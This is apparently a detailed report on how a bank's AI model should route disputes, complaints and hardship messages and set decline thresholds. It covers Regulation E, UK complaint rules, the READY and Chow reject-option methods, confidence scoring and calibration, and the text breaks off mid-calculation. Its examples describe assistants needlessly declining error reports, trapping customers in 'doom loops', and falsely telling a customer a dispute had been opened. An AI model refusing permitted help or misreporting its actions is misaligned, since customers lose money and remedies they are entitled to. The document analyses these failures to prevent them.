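Regulation E protects US consumers who dispute electronic payments. Sonbuchner (2025), a Federal Reserve examiner, writes in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* that a bank must begin investigating promptly, even if the customer reports the error orally. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or 20 for a new account. If it needs longer, it must generally credit the disputed amount in the meantime. It cannot make the customer visit a branch, approach the merchant or file a police report before it starts investigating.

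An assistant can appear careful but break the rules on resolving errors if it waits for a customer to supply a missing account number. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a notice of error without the number is still effective if the bank can identify the account, which it usually can when the customer has logged in. The assistant may ask for more details, but it should pass the dispute on without waiting for them.

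A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address. If it does, it must have reasonable procedures for referring customers who use another channel. An assistant that declines to take an error report without giving the number or address has not referred the customer.

Suppose a logged-in customer tells the assistant on Monday 1 June 2026 that a stranger has made a $400 payment from her account. The assistant replies only that it cannot help, and she phones the bank on 16 June. If the chat message counts as notice, the ten business days ran out on 15 June, before anyone had investigated the payment or credited her account. If the bank accepts notice only by phone, the ten days may not have started, but the bank has still failed to refer her. Either way, the decline put the bank in breach, even though the assistant said nothing false.

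A customer who asks whether the rent has gone out, without claiming that anything is wrong, is asking a routine question. But Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* notes that a request for more information to find out whether an error has occurred counts as notice of an error. A message such as "What is this $40 payment? I don't recognise it" should therefore go to the disputes team. A needless handover takes a few minutes of staff time, but a missed dispute can leave the customer without the money for weeks.

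Large US banks have a wider duty to answer. *Response to consumer complaints and inquiries* (12 U.S.C. § 5534) requires them to comply "in a timely manner" with customers' requests for information about their accounts. It covers banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, according to a CFPB (2023) advisory opinion. The exceptions include information that a bank collects to prevent fraud or money laundering and information that another law makes confidential, so the duty does not conflict with the secrecy of suspicious activity reports. The section also requires these banks to respond to regulators about customers' complaints.

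In the UK, a customer can make a complaint without using the word. The FCA's definition covers any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service that alleges loss, distress or inconvenience. If a customer says "Your adviser's figure cost me £11,925", the assistant therefore needs to record a complaint as well as explain the charge. The firm must acknowledge the complaint promptly and generally has eight weeks to send a final response, or 15 business days for most complaints about payments.

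Signs of hardship can also appear in messages about something else. A customer might write "I've lost my job, so can you tell me when my card payment is due?" The assistant can give the date with complete confidence and still miss the job loss, which matters most. FCA rules on consumer credit require lenders to treat customers in or approaching arrears with forbearance, which may mean accepting lower payments for a time. A firm should therefore check every message, including those the assistant can answer, for disputes, complaints and signs of hardship before it applies any other test.

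### What happened to the CFPB's work on chatbots

The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* described what happens when a chatbot cannot help and offers no way to reach a person. By then, the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and an estimated 37% of Americans had dealt with one in 2022. Some customers got stuck in what the CFPB called "doom loops" of repeated, unhelpful replies. One had a credit card payment due that day, could not reach anyone to take it and expected a late fee. A chat agent told another customer that the bank would open a dispute, but a week later the customer found that nobody had done so.

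The CFPB chose these cases from complaints, so they illustrate how chatbots fail but not how often. Many banks were also using simple systems that recognised only certain words. A modern language model would understand more of what those customers wrote, but without a handover it still could not resolve their problems.

The report created no legal duties, as the CFPB stated in a footnote. In August 2024 the agency planned to issue rules or guidance on "ineffective and time-wasting chatbots", according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to ‘crack down’ on bank chatbots* (2024). After a change of administration, it instead withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. Morgan Lewis's status lists, updated in April 2026, include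 neither the chatbot report nor any later guidance on the subject.

The withdrawn documents included the 2023 opinion on large banks' duty to give customers information. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB (2025) objected to the opinion's treatment of fees but acknowledged that the statute requires a timely response, so that duty remains. The agency also began removing thousands of pages from its website in May 2026, according to Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026), but left its regulations in place. The chatbot report was still online in July without an archive label, but the CFPB now marks its blog post about the report as archived. A bank can use the report as a list of failures to test for, but should not cite it as a rule.

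A 2026 dispute gives some idea of the CFPB's current approach. Bilt, a company whose credit cards let customers pay rent, moved to new banking partners in February. Truthdig's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?* reports that rent payments went missing or were withdrawn twice, and that customers complained they could not get past chatbots to a person. In March, a consumer group also complained to the CFPB about Bilt's AI chatbots, according to Banking Dive. Bilt admitted to "gaps in service" and said it had added customer service capacity.

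In June the CFPB announced that Bilt would refund fees to more than 500 newly identified customers, without enforcement action. The CFPB's statement did not mention chatbots, so the case set no standard for them. Bilt still had to pay for the failed payments and hire more help, and a working handover might have reduced those costs.

### Out-of-scope requests in Singapore's handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* briefly covers requests that fall outside a system's purpose. Banks including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan contributed to it, drawing on more than thirty uses of generative AI. The cover is dated May 2025, but the association published it on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

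For tools that summarise documents or extract facts from them, the handbook suggests a filter that automatically rejects irrelevant prompts. For coding tools, it suggests a filter that detects requests beyond the intended use and tells the user. It recommends these filters only where the risk justifies them. Banks can also check the model's output before releasing it, and then reject the prompt, generate a new response or add a qualifier.

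The handbook also asks banks to escalate outputs that need investigation and, where necessary, to contact users to correct those outputs. But none of the controls in its text passes a rejected prompt to a person. That may be acceptable for employees, who can ask a colleague instead, but it is riskier for customers. If a customer types "I didn't make this payment" into a tool that summarises bank statements, the prompt is irrelevant to the tool but gives the bank notice of a disputed payment. A bank that follows the handbook should check rejected prompts for messages like this and pass them to a person.

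### Two cases where compliance officers might disagree

If a customer asks why the bank has put a transfer on hold, one compliance officer would let the assistant explain ordinary holds, such as those for a mistyped account number. The customer may need the money for rent and could correct the number at once. Most holds have nothing to do with a suspicious activity report, and the law does not make every fact about an account secret.

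Another officer would give every customer the same reply and pass all the questions to staff. If the assistant explains the innocent holds, a customer who gets no explanation may guess the reason. Suppose a bank places 1,000 holds a month, of which 600 are for mistyped details, 390 are for routine fraud checks and ten are linked to reports. If everyone gets the same reply, each customer has a 1% chance of being among the ten. If the assistant explains the mistyped details, the chance for those who still get the standard reply rises to 2.5%, or ten in 400. If it explains the routine checks as well, only the ten customers get the standard reply, which reveals that their holds are linked to reports.

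Explaining only the mistyped details seems a reasonable compromise, since it helps 600 people and still leaves the ten among 390 others who get no explanation. The stricter officer can fairly object that the bank has no permission to reveal even a little, and that the numbers may be less favourable in a quiet month.

In the other case, a customer writes that money is tight this month and asks to move a credit card payment by two weeks. One officer would let the assistant change the date because the change is simple and may prevent a missed payment. A compulsory conversation about debt could discourage people from asking, and would take up the time of staff who deal with customers already in arrears.

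A colleague might see the message as a sign that the customer will soon fall into arrears, and want a person to take over. A later payment date may only postpone the missed payment, and the customer may not know that the lender could reduce the payments or freeze interest. Offering an optional call may not be enough, because people in serious difficulty can be the least willing to accept one.

The customer's account history may help to decide whether to hand over the request. If the customer has never missed a payment, the assistant could change the payment date and explain what support is available. If there is a recent missed payment or a growing overdraft, the case for a handover is much stronger. The officers could still disagree about how much evidence of financial difficulty to require.

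### Ten example requests

The table applies these rules to ten requests and uses the compromises above for the two disputed cases. Each handover should give the customer a reference and a date for the reply.

| Request | Reason | Correct behaviour | Who receives the case | What the reply should say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What early repayment charge will I pay?" The offer does not specify which balance applies. | Missing evidence | Decline and hand over | Mortgage team | The offer does not settle the figure, and the team will confirm it in writing. |
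| "When does my fixed rate end?" The customer has two mortgages. | Missing premise | Ask | Nobody yet | Which of the two mortgages do you mean? |
| "What did I pay in fees across my five accounts?" Two calculations disagree. | Low confidence | Decline and hand over | Account services | The assistant could not calculate a reliable total, so staff will check it. |
| "Which fund should I buy for retirement?" | No authority to recommend | Decline to choose; offer facts | Qualified adviser | The assistant cannot recommend a fund but can explain fees and risks or arrange a call. |
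| "Have you reported me for money laundering?" | No authority to disclose | Decline, whether or not a report exists | Financial crime team | The bank does not discuss whether such reports exist, and every customer gets this reply. |
| "Why did you refuse my loan?" | No authority to infer reasons; duty to give them | Repeat the recorded reasons or hand over | Lending team | The specific reasons on record, or when the team will send them. |
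| "I didn't make this $400 payment." | Duty to investigate | Record the time and hand over at once | Disputes team | The bank has received the report and is investigating; there is no need to contact the merchant first. |
| "Your adviser's mistake cost me money." | Duty to handle a complaint | Record the complaint and hand over | Complaints team | The bank has recorded a complaint and will investigate it. |
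| "Why is my transfer on hold?" (disputed) | Possible confidentiality | Explain mistyped details; otherwise use the standard reply | Payments team | How to correct the details, or that the team is reviewing the transfer and will be in touch. |
| "Money is tight. Can I pay my card two weeks later?" (disputed) | Possible hardship | Change the date; hand over if the account shows other signs of difficulty | Financial support team, if needed | The new date, what support is available and how to reach a person. |

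## Setting the decline rate from the costs

After a firm has applied its fixed rules and dealt with missing facts and documents, the remaining requests are ones its assistant is allowed to answer but could get wrong. The share of these that the assistant should decline depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with a decline.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to make this comparison comes from early machines for reading printed characters, which had to name a smudged letter or reject it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a loss to each outcome and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

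Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, D the cost of a decline and p the chance that the answer is right. In the simplest version a right answer costs nothing, and whoever takes over a declined request always gets it right. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W, while a decline costs D. The assistant should answer when answering is cheaper:

- (1 − p) × W < D
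- dividing both sides by W, 1 − p < D / W
- rearranging, p > 1 − D / W

If a decline costs $12 and a wrong answer costs $40, the ratio of the two costs is 0.3, and the assistant should answer when it is more than 70% likely to be right. Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio. The firm also doesn't need to know the exact probability that an answer is right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

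*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that assigns separate values to a right answer, a wrong answer, a decline that withheld a right answer and a decline that withheld a wrong one. It reduces to Chow's rule if a right answer is worth zero and both declines cost the same. If the firm instead values an immediate right answer at $8, the threshold becomes (W − D) / (W + 8), which is about 58% rather than 70% when W is $40. The examples below omit this value.

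### Ten thousand requests in four groups

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A bank receives 10,000 requests and sorts them into four groups by how likely the assistant is to answer correctly. Each decline costs $12, which is 15 minutes of staff time at $48 an hour.

| Group | Requests | Chance of being right | Wrong answers if all answered | Cost per answer, W = $40 | W = $400 | W = $4,000 |
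|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,000 | 99.5% | 25 | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| Routine | 2,500 | 98% | 50 | $0.80 | $8 | $80 |
| Hard | 1,500 | 90% | 150 | $4 | $40 | $400 |
| Very hard | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | $16 | $160 | $1,600 |

The assistant should decline a group when an answer costs more than $12 on average. At W = $40, only the very hard group exceeds $12, so the best decline rate is 10%. At W = $400, the hard group does too, which raises the best rate to 25%. At W = $4,000, even answers in the easy group cost $20 on average, so the assistant should decline everything.

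| Decline rate | Wrong answers released | Total cost, W = $40 | W = $400 | W = $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 625 | $25,000 | $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 10% | 225 | $21,000 | $102,000 | $912,000 |
| 25% | 75 | $33,000 | $60,000 | $330,000 |
| 50% | 25 | $61,000 | $70,000 | $160,000 |
| 100% | 0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

If a bank whose errors cost $4,000 each copied the 10% decline rate of a bank whose errors cost $40 each, it would pay $912,000. Having staff do all the work would cost it $120,000. The best rate also depends on the mix of requests. If 1,000 of the easy requests were very hard instead, the best rate at W = $40 would double to 20%, but the threshold would stay at 70%.

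The calculation relies on the bank's estimates of how likely each answer is to be right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. If routine answers were right only 96% of the time, each one released would cost the bank an average of $16 at W = $400, which is $4 more than declining. Subramani and colleagues score confidence estimates separately for low, medium and high thresholds. The three thresholds here (70%, 97% and 99.7%) are all in their high band, so a bank should check its estimates most carefully in that range.

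### When the person who takes over can be wrong

Suppose the staff who take over declined requests get 2% of them wrong. A decline then costs D + 0.02W. At W = $4,000, that is $12 + $80, or $92. An easy answer costs $20 and a routine one $80, so the assistant should answer both and decline only the hard and very hard requests, which lowers the best decline rate from 100% to 25%.

| Decline rate, W = $4,000 | Errors by the assistant | Errors by staff | Total cost |
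|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 20 | $992,000 |
| 25% | 75 | 50 | $530,000 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | $560,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | $920,000 |

Declining everything now produces 200 errors, compared with 125 at a rate of 25%. Staff are four times as likely as the assistant to get an easy request wrong. On routine requests both are wrong 2% of the time, so a handover adds $12 without preventing any errors. The best rate in this example stays at 25% however large W becomes.

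This result depends on staff making mistakes as often on easy requests as on hard ones, which is unlikely. If they got only 0.1% of easy requests and 0.5% of routine ones wrong, declining would cost $16 per easy request and $32 per routine one. Both are cheaper than letting the assistant answer, so the best decline rate would return to 100%. A bank whose errors are costly should therefore measure its reviewers' mistakes separately for each type of request. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, as this requires.

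### READY: testing the model and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this idea into a test that a firm can run before release. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of its developers work at the company Scale AI. The framework measures the reliability of the whole system, including the people who take over:

- reliability = coverage × accuracy of the released answers + decline rate × success rate of the reviewers

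For the bank above, at a 25% decline rate, this is 0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 98%, or 98.75%.

The firm runs the model on a set of cases and records whether each result was right and how confident the model was. It uses half the cases to find the cheapest threshold that meets a reliability target, then tests that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in this test reaches the target.

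Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A firm that compared only the accuracy scores would not have known that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review.

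GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was too low to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the one setting that met the target sent every case to a person. The researchers aimed five percentage points above each target when they chose thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of these thresholds qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin. A bank that chooses thresholds that just meet an error ceiling on its test data should expect many of them to fail on new cases.

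The percentages do not apply to finance, where a 76% target would usually be far too low. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received. When they assumed 80% instead, the average share of cases sent to people rose from 53% to 76%.

Fallible reviewers raise the decline rate here, but lowered it in the previous example, because READY fixes a reliability target whereas Chow's rule minimises cost. Suppose the bank allows at most 150 errors in its 10,000 requests, including errors by staff. With perfect reviewers, it can meet this limit by declining 17.5% of requests. If reviewers err 2% of the time, each handover prevents fewer errors and the bank must decline about 22%. If they err 5% of the time, it cannot meet the limit, because even the best choice of handovers leaves 200 errors.

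READY also reports the minimum share of their cases that reviewers had to resolve for the system to qualify. This was 67.7% at Sonnet 5's threshold and 80.5% at GPT-5.4's. A bank could compare these figures with a graded sample of its own reviewers' work.

### Error ceilings and limits on staff

Instead of setting a price on errors, many firms fix the highest error rate they will accept or the number of requests their staff can take over. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy has the same form under all three methods: answer when the risk of error is below some cut-off and decline when it is above. At the cut-off itself, the model may have to choose at random which requests to answer. The three methods can still put the cut-off in different places, as they do for the four groups when W is $400 and reviewers make no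 mistakes.

| Method | Decline rate | Wrong answers released | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | 25% | 75 | 1.0% | $60,000 |
| Error ceiling of 2% | 15.6% | 169 | 2.0% | $86,200 |
| Staff for 1,000 handovers | 10% | 225 | 2.5% | $102,000 |

The ceiling applies to the average error rate, and the easy and routine requests have a combined error rate of 1%, so the assistant can answer 937 of the hard requests even though each has a 10% chance of error. At W = $400, the bank loses an average of $28 on each of those answers. The bank would also have to choose at random which hard requests to decline, and two customers with the same question could get different treatment. That would be difficult to defend to an examiner, so it is better to decline the whole group or find a feature that divides it.

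If the cost rule requires more declines than the ceiling does, as it does here, the bank should follow the cost rule, since the ceiling is only the maximum risk allowed. At W = $40, the model declines only 10% of requests under the cost rule, which leaves a selective risk of 2.5%, above the 2% ceiling. The bank should then keep to the ceiling, which costs about $4,500 more, and check whether it has underestimated W.

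A shortage of staff is harder to resolve. With room for only 1,000 handovers, the bank cannot meet the 2% ceiling, which needs 1,563. If it declines them anyway, requests will wait in a queue, and some of them may have legal deadlines. If it lowers the threshold to suit the staff rota, customers will get more wrong answers. It has three better options:

- Pay for more staff. At W = $400, handing over a hard request avoids $40 of expected errors, so overtime is worth buying at up to $40 per request.
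- Offer the assistant for only about 6,400 of the 10,000 requests, which is as many as the staff can support, and leave the others to existing channels.
- Use a better model. If it raised accuracy on the hard group from 90% to 98%, the assistant could decline only the very hard requests. Selective risk would be 1.2% and the total cost $54,000.

The third option is often cheap compared with the errors it prevents. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that models that reason at length were worth their higher price on difficult mathematics problems if an error cost more than one cent and waiting time did not matter.

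When reviewers are scarce, sending them the riskiest requests may not be best. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value* with 720 answers, two-thirds of them based on questions about financial tables and text. They deliberately made half the answers wrong. Reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, so at least 60% of the wrong ones would go unchecked under any ranking. Ranking by risk alone gave reviewers about 43 repairable errors, while a ranking that also considered how serious an error was and how easy it was to correct gave them about 102.

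The second ranking favoured wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the table, and missed every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. It also left more of the total severity unchecked. The measure does not count the benefit of blocking an answer that a reviewer cannot repair, although blocking it would still protect a bank's customer. For handovers, a bank should rank requests by how much a person would reduce the chance of error. If the assistant errs 40% of the time on a request and staff err 35% of the time, a handover reduces the chance of error by five percentage points. If the assistant errs 10% of the time and staff 1%, the reduction is nine points, so the second request should go first if the costs are the same.

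### Errors without an obvious price

A compliance officer might object that nobody knows W, because fines are rare and a customer's distress or lost trust has no market price. Franc and colleagues accept that costs are hard to set when errors and declines are measured in different units, which is one reason to use a ceiling.

Zellinger and Thomson use medical diagnosis to show how to estimate the cost of an error that rarely leads to a visible loss. They take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and assume that two-thirds of cases involve a real error. They put the chance of a lawsuit at one in 100,000 diagnoses and the chance of an error at one in 100. About one error in 1,500 therefore leads to a lawsuit, so each error costs $333 on average, though they also give the estimate as about $1,000 in the same calculation. With the four groups and perfect reviewers, the best decline rate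 would be 25% at $333 and 50% at $1,000.

A bank could apply the same method to complaints. If an upheld complaint costs $10,000 and one wrong answer in 200 leads to one, the cost per error is $50. If one in 25 does, it is $400. But this counts only the bank's own losses. If a wrong repayment figure costs each affected customer $3,000 and one in ten complains and receives a refund, the bank pays an average of $300 per error, while the harm is still $3,000. The bank should use the larger figure, or it will tolerate more errors that affect customers who are less likely to complain.

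Because such estimates are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best choice over a range of costs. The ranges for the four groups, with D = $12, are as follows.

| Best decline rate | W if reviewers are always right | W if reviewers err 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Under $30 | Under $32 |
| 10% | $30 to $120 | $32 to $150 |
| 25% | $120 to $600 | Over $150 |
| 50% | $600 to $2,400 | Never |
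| 100% | Over $2,400 | Never |

If reviewers err 2% of the time, two managers who put W at $200 and $20,000 should agree on a 25% decline rate. If their estimates are $50 and $400, they need to compare what each mistake would cost. Declining 25% when W is $50 wastes $12,000, and declining 10% when W is $400 wastes $30,000. The bank should choose 25% unless it thinks $50 is more than two and a half times as likely as $400. It should also vary D, since doubling the cost of a decline doubles every boundary in the table.

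Cost ranges are less useful for very rare events. Suppose a bank has found 3,000 wrong answers and none has led to a fine. The true rate of fines per wrong answer could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If a fine would be $20 million, the risk of one could add anything from almost nothing to $20,000 to W. With perfect reviewers, that range covers every decline rate in the table. The objection is right in this case, because the bank cannot determine the figure from its records.

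A hard limit should then replace the cost. The bank could set a maximum rate for a named severe error, such as giving a borrower the wrong loan payoff amount, and apply the cost rule only to policies that stay within that limit. READY includes an optional limit on either the chance of a severe event or the average loss in the worst cases. Chatrath and colleagues advise setting the limit before seeing the test results, and treating a sample with too few severe cases as insufficient evidence. To show that a severe error occurs in fewer than one answer in 1,000, a bank would need about 3,000 graded answers with no such error.

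A bank could also limit declines instead of errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids setting costs by limiting how often a system may abstain. This would protect the bank's staff from overload, but the bank would still need a limit on errors to protect its customers.

Even a ceiling on the error rate implies a cost per wrong answer, which the bank can calculate. With perfect reviewers, a 2% ceiling in the four-group example is the cheapest choice only if a wrong answer costs $120. A 0.5% ceiling, which restricts the assistant to easy requests, makes sense only if a wrong answer costs between $600 and $2,400. A board that sets a 0.5% ceiling but believes a wrong answer costs $200 is paying staff $12 per request to handle 2,500 routine requests, when the assistant's errors on them would cost an average of $4 per request.

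## Measuring confidence and fixing the threshold

Once a bank has set an error ceiling or worked out its costs, it has to decide which answers to release. It needs a confidence score that ranks right answers above wrong ones, and enough graded cases to find where on that ranking errors become too frequent. No score works equally well on every kind of question, and a small sample can make a bad threshold look safe.

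### Four confidence scores and how they fail

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order. Each extra token lowers the total, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. Averaging the logarithms removes this penalty and, converted back to a probability, gives 0.88 per token here. But the average can also hide one low-probability token among many high-probability ones, such as the figure in "The early repayment charge is £3,000".

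A bank can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even if the vendor does not disclose token probabilities. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, cites earlier studies in which these numbers depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. Models may also use few distinct values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five in the READY test, which left few places to set a threshold.

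Another score measures how often a model gives the same answer when the system asks it the same question several times, with some randomness. If four of five replies give £11,925, the score is 80%. For free text, the system first groups replies that mean the same thing. A common measure, semantic entropy, then captures how widely the replies spread across those groups. Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake every time. An assistant that wrongly applies the early repayment charge to the remaining balance will give about £3,000 in all five replies and score 100%.

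In self-verification, the system shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the next token. This takes one extra pass through the model, but the model may repeat its original mistake when it checks the answer.

### A test of self-verification

In May 2026 Phalod tested self-verification on five small open models, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, then judged whether its choice was correct. Phalod compared the self-verification score with two scores that need no second pass, that average and the plain sum of the log-probabilities. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most.

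| Score | ARC: coverage at 10% error | ARC: coverage at 20% error | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: coverage at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Self-verification | 46.3% | 66.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Summed log-probability | 33.4% | 67.9% | 11.8% | 35.1% |

The rise from 0.9% to 46.3% on ARC is large partly because the average was a weak score. Given one right and one wrong answer, the average ranked the right one higher only 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, 75.3% for the sum and 88.6% for self-verification. The sum sometimes selected different answers, so its coverage depends on those answers as well as its ranking. Even so, a bank that compared self-verification only with the average would have missed the sum, which needs less compute and did almost as well on ARC and far better on TruthfulQA.

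On TruthfulQA, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's ranking score from 59.3% to 66.7%, but coverage at 10% error did not rise. Coverage at a low error rate depends on the most confident answers, so a few wrong ones among them are enough to keep it low, even when the ranking score, which averages over all pairs of answers, improves.

Other models did worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B, ranked its own answers on ARC slightly worse than chance when it checked them. TinyLlama scored 36.3% on TruthfulQA, so it tended to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the verification prompt raised the TruthfulQA score from 54.8% to 62.0%.

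These percentages will not carry over to the models that banks buy, which are much stronger and write free text. A bank's own questions may also include both kinds of difficulty. A second look might catch an error in adding up fees, but it may not catch a widespread misunderstanding about which balance a charge applies to. Phalod warns that the two question sets differ in several ways, so the type of error may not explain the gap. A bank therefore has to compare scores on its own graded questions, at the error ceiling it plans to use.

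### Testing whether an answer follows from its evidence

An assistant can also give a confident answer from its training data when the documents provided do not contain one. If a user asks who runs Procter & Gamble, it may name a chief executive even though the documents only describe the company's products. The name may be out of date, but repeated samples will probably give the same name.

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether a model is relying on memory. Software consistently replaces the names of people, organisations and places in the question and passages with invented ones, and shifts dates by a few years. If Procter & Gamble has become "Verathen Group", the model's memory of its chief executive is much less likely to influence the answer. The model answers the question in three such altered versions, or "worlds", and the system translates any invented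 names in the answers back. It releases the original answer only if at least two of the three agree with it.

With GPT-5.1, this method declined only 0.5% of the questions in MIRAGE, a set of answerable questions, and 70.1% of those in FaithEval, where the passages never contain the answer. A check that scores whether the evidence is sufficient declined slightly more of the unanswerable questions, 70.7%, but also declined 49.6% of the MIRAGE questions. When the researchers used well-known real names instead of invented ones, the method's overall reliability score fell by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

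Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 hard unanswerable cases, chosen because agreement across samples and the sufficiency check both favoured answering. Twin Worlds declined 71% of them, compared with 9% for agreement across samples and 11% for the sufficiency check. Those two low figures are largely a result of how the cases were chosen. Twin Worlds does catch many errors the other two miss, but it still answered 29% of the cases. It needs four passes per question and took 3.8 seconds with GPT-5.1, against 1.6 seconds for a single pass.

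Twin Worlds has a serious gap for financial work because it tests names but not yet numbers or clauses. In Nandula's test, a model took Bank of America's figure from the wrong column. Renaming the bank would leave the columns unchanged, so the model could make the same error in every world and pass. Shifting dates can also make the system decline for no good reason, because if a customer asks whether a charge still applies today, moving its end date by three years may change the right answer. A bank could use the method for questions about who owns, runs or guarantees something, and check figures against their source separately.

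### Checking calibration

The cost rule compares a score with a probability such as 97%, so it works only if the score is calibrated. To check this, a bank can sort graded answers into bands by score and compare the scores in each band with the share of its answers that were right. If answers with scores between 97% and 100% are right only 94% of the time, the scores in that band are too high.

The bank can correct this by replacing the raw score with the success rate it observed in that band on cases it set aside for this. Another method, temperature scaling, adjusts all the model's probabilities with one fitted number. Phalod fitted that number on 20% of the questions, but temperature scaling did not consistently match the best of the other scores.

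A calibration correction that leaves the scores in the same order cannot improve the choice of which requests to decline. Better ranking does not guarantee better calibration. In some of Phalod's tests, self-verification ranked answers better than the average log-probability but gave less accurate probabilities. A bank that sets its threshold to stay under an error limit can use an uncalibrated score, because it can count how many errors each threshold lets through on graded cases.

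### From graded cases to a threshold

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, describe a procedure for setting such a threshold. A bank could adapt it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recent permitted requests, and keep it out of training and prompt-writing.
2. Have the assistant draft an answer to every request, including those it would normally decline, and have qualified staff grade the drafts.
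3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the grades.
4. At each threshold, count the answers the assistant would release and how many are wrong, then plot selective risk against coverage.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
6. Start with the strictest threshold and loosen it one step at a time until the bound exceeds the ceiling. Use the last threshold that passed.

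The bound in step 5 is necessary because a sample can contain fewer errors than usual by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest true error rate at which a sample with this few errors would still occur 5% of the time. In this hypothetical example, a bank has graded 2,000 requests and set a ceiling of 2%.

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
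|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 4 | 40% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 12 | 60% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 24 | 75% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.70 | 1,700 | 51 | 85% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The bank should choose 0.90, because at 0.80 the observed error rate is below the ceiling but the bound is above it. If the bank graded 8,000 requests and found the same proportions, the bound at 0.80 would fall to 1.9% and the threshold would pass. The bank could then use 0.80, which would raise coverage from 60% to 75%.

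The bank might still prefer a threshold of 0.90. Lowering it to 0.80 releases 300 more answers, of which 12 (4%) are wrong. A decline costs $12, so releasing them saves money only if a wrong answer costs less than $300. The average error rate of 1.6% doesn't show this, so a bank should also look at the error rate among the answers that each lower threshold adds.

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested their method on general-knowledge questions with error targets of 15% to 23%. With Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, the average error on new CommonsenseQA questions was 14.2% when they used half the data to set the threshold and 13.1% when they used a tenth. These targets are much looser than a bank would accept. The researchers also counted a free-text reply as right if it was similar enough to the reference sentence. A bank's graders need to check figures exactly, because a reply with one wrong digit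 might pass such a similarity test.

For long replies, the bank needs a rule about what counts as one error. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets the threshold for individual claims and makes the doubtful ones vaguer. It set the threshold using 30% of the prompts and kept the error rate close to the target on the rest. In a mortgage reply, "a charge applies" may be true but useless to someone who asked for the amount, so the bank should count that answer as a decline.

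### How many cases the bound needs

Suppose the true error rate is 1%. Each released answer then has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of finding no errors in n answers is 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, a bank needs this chance to be at most 5%:

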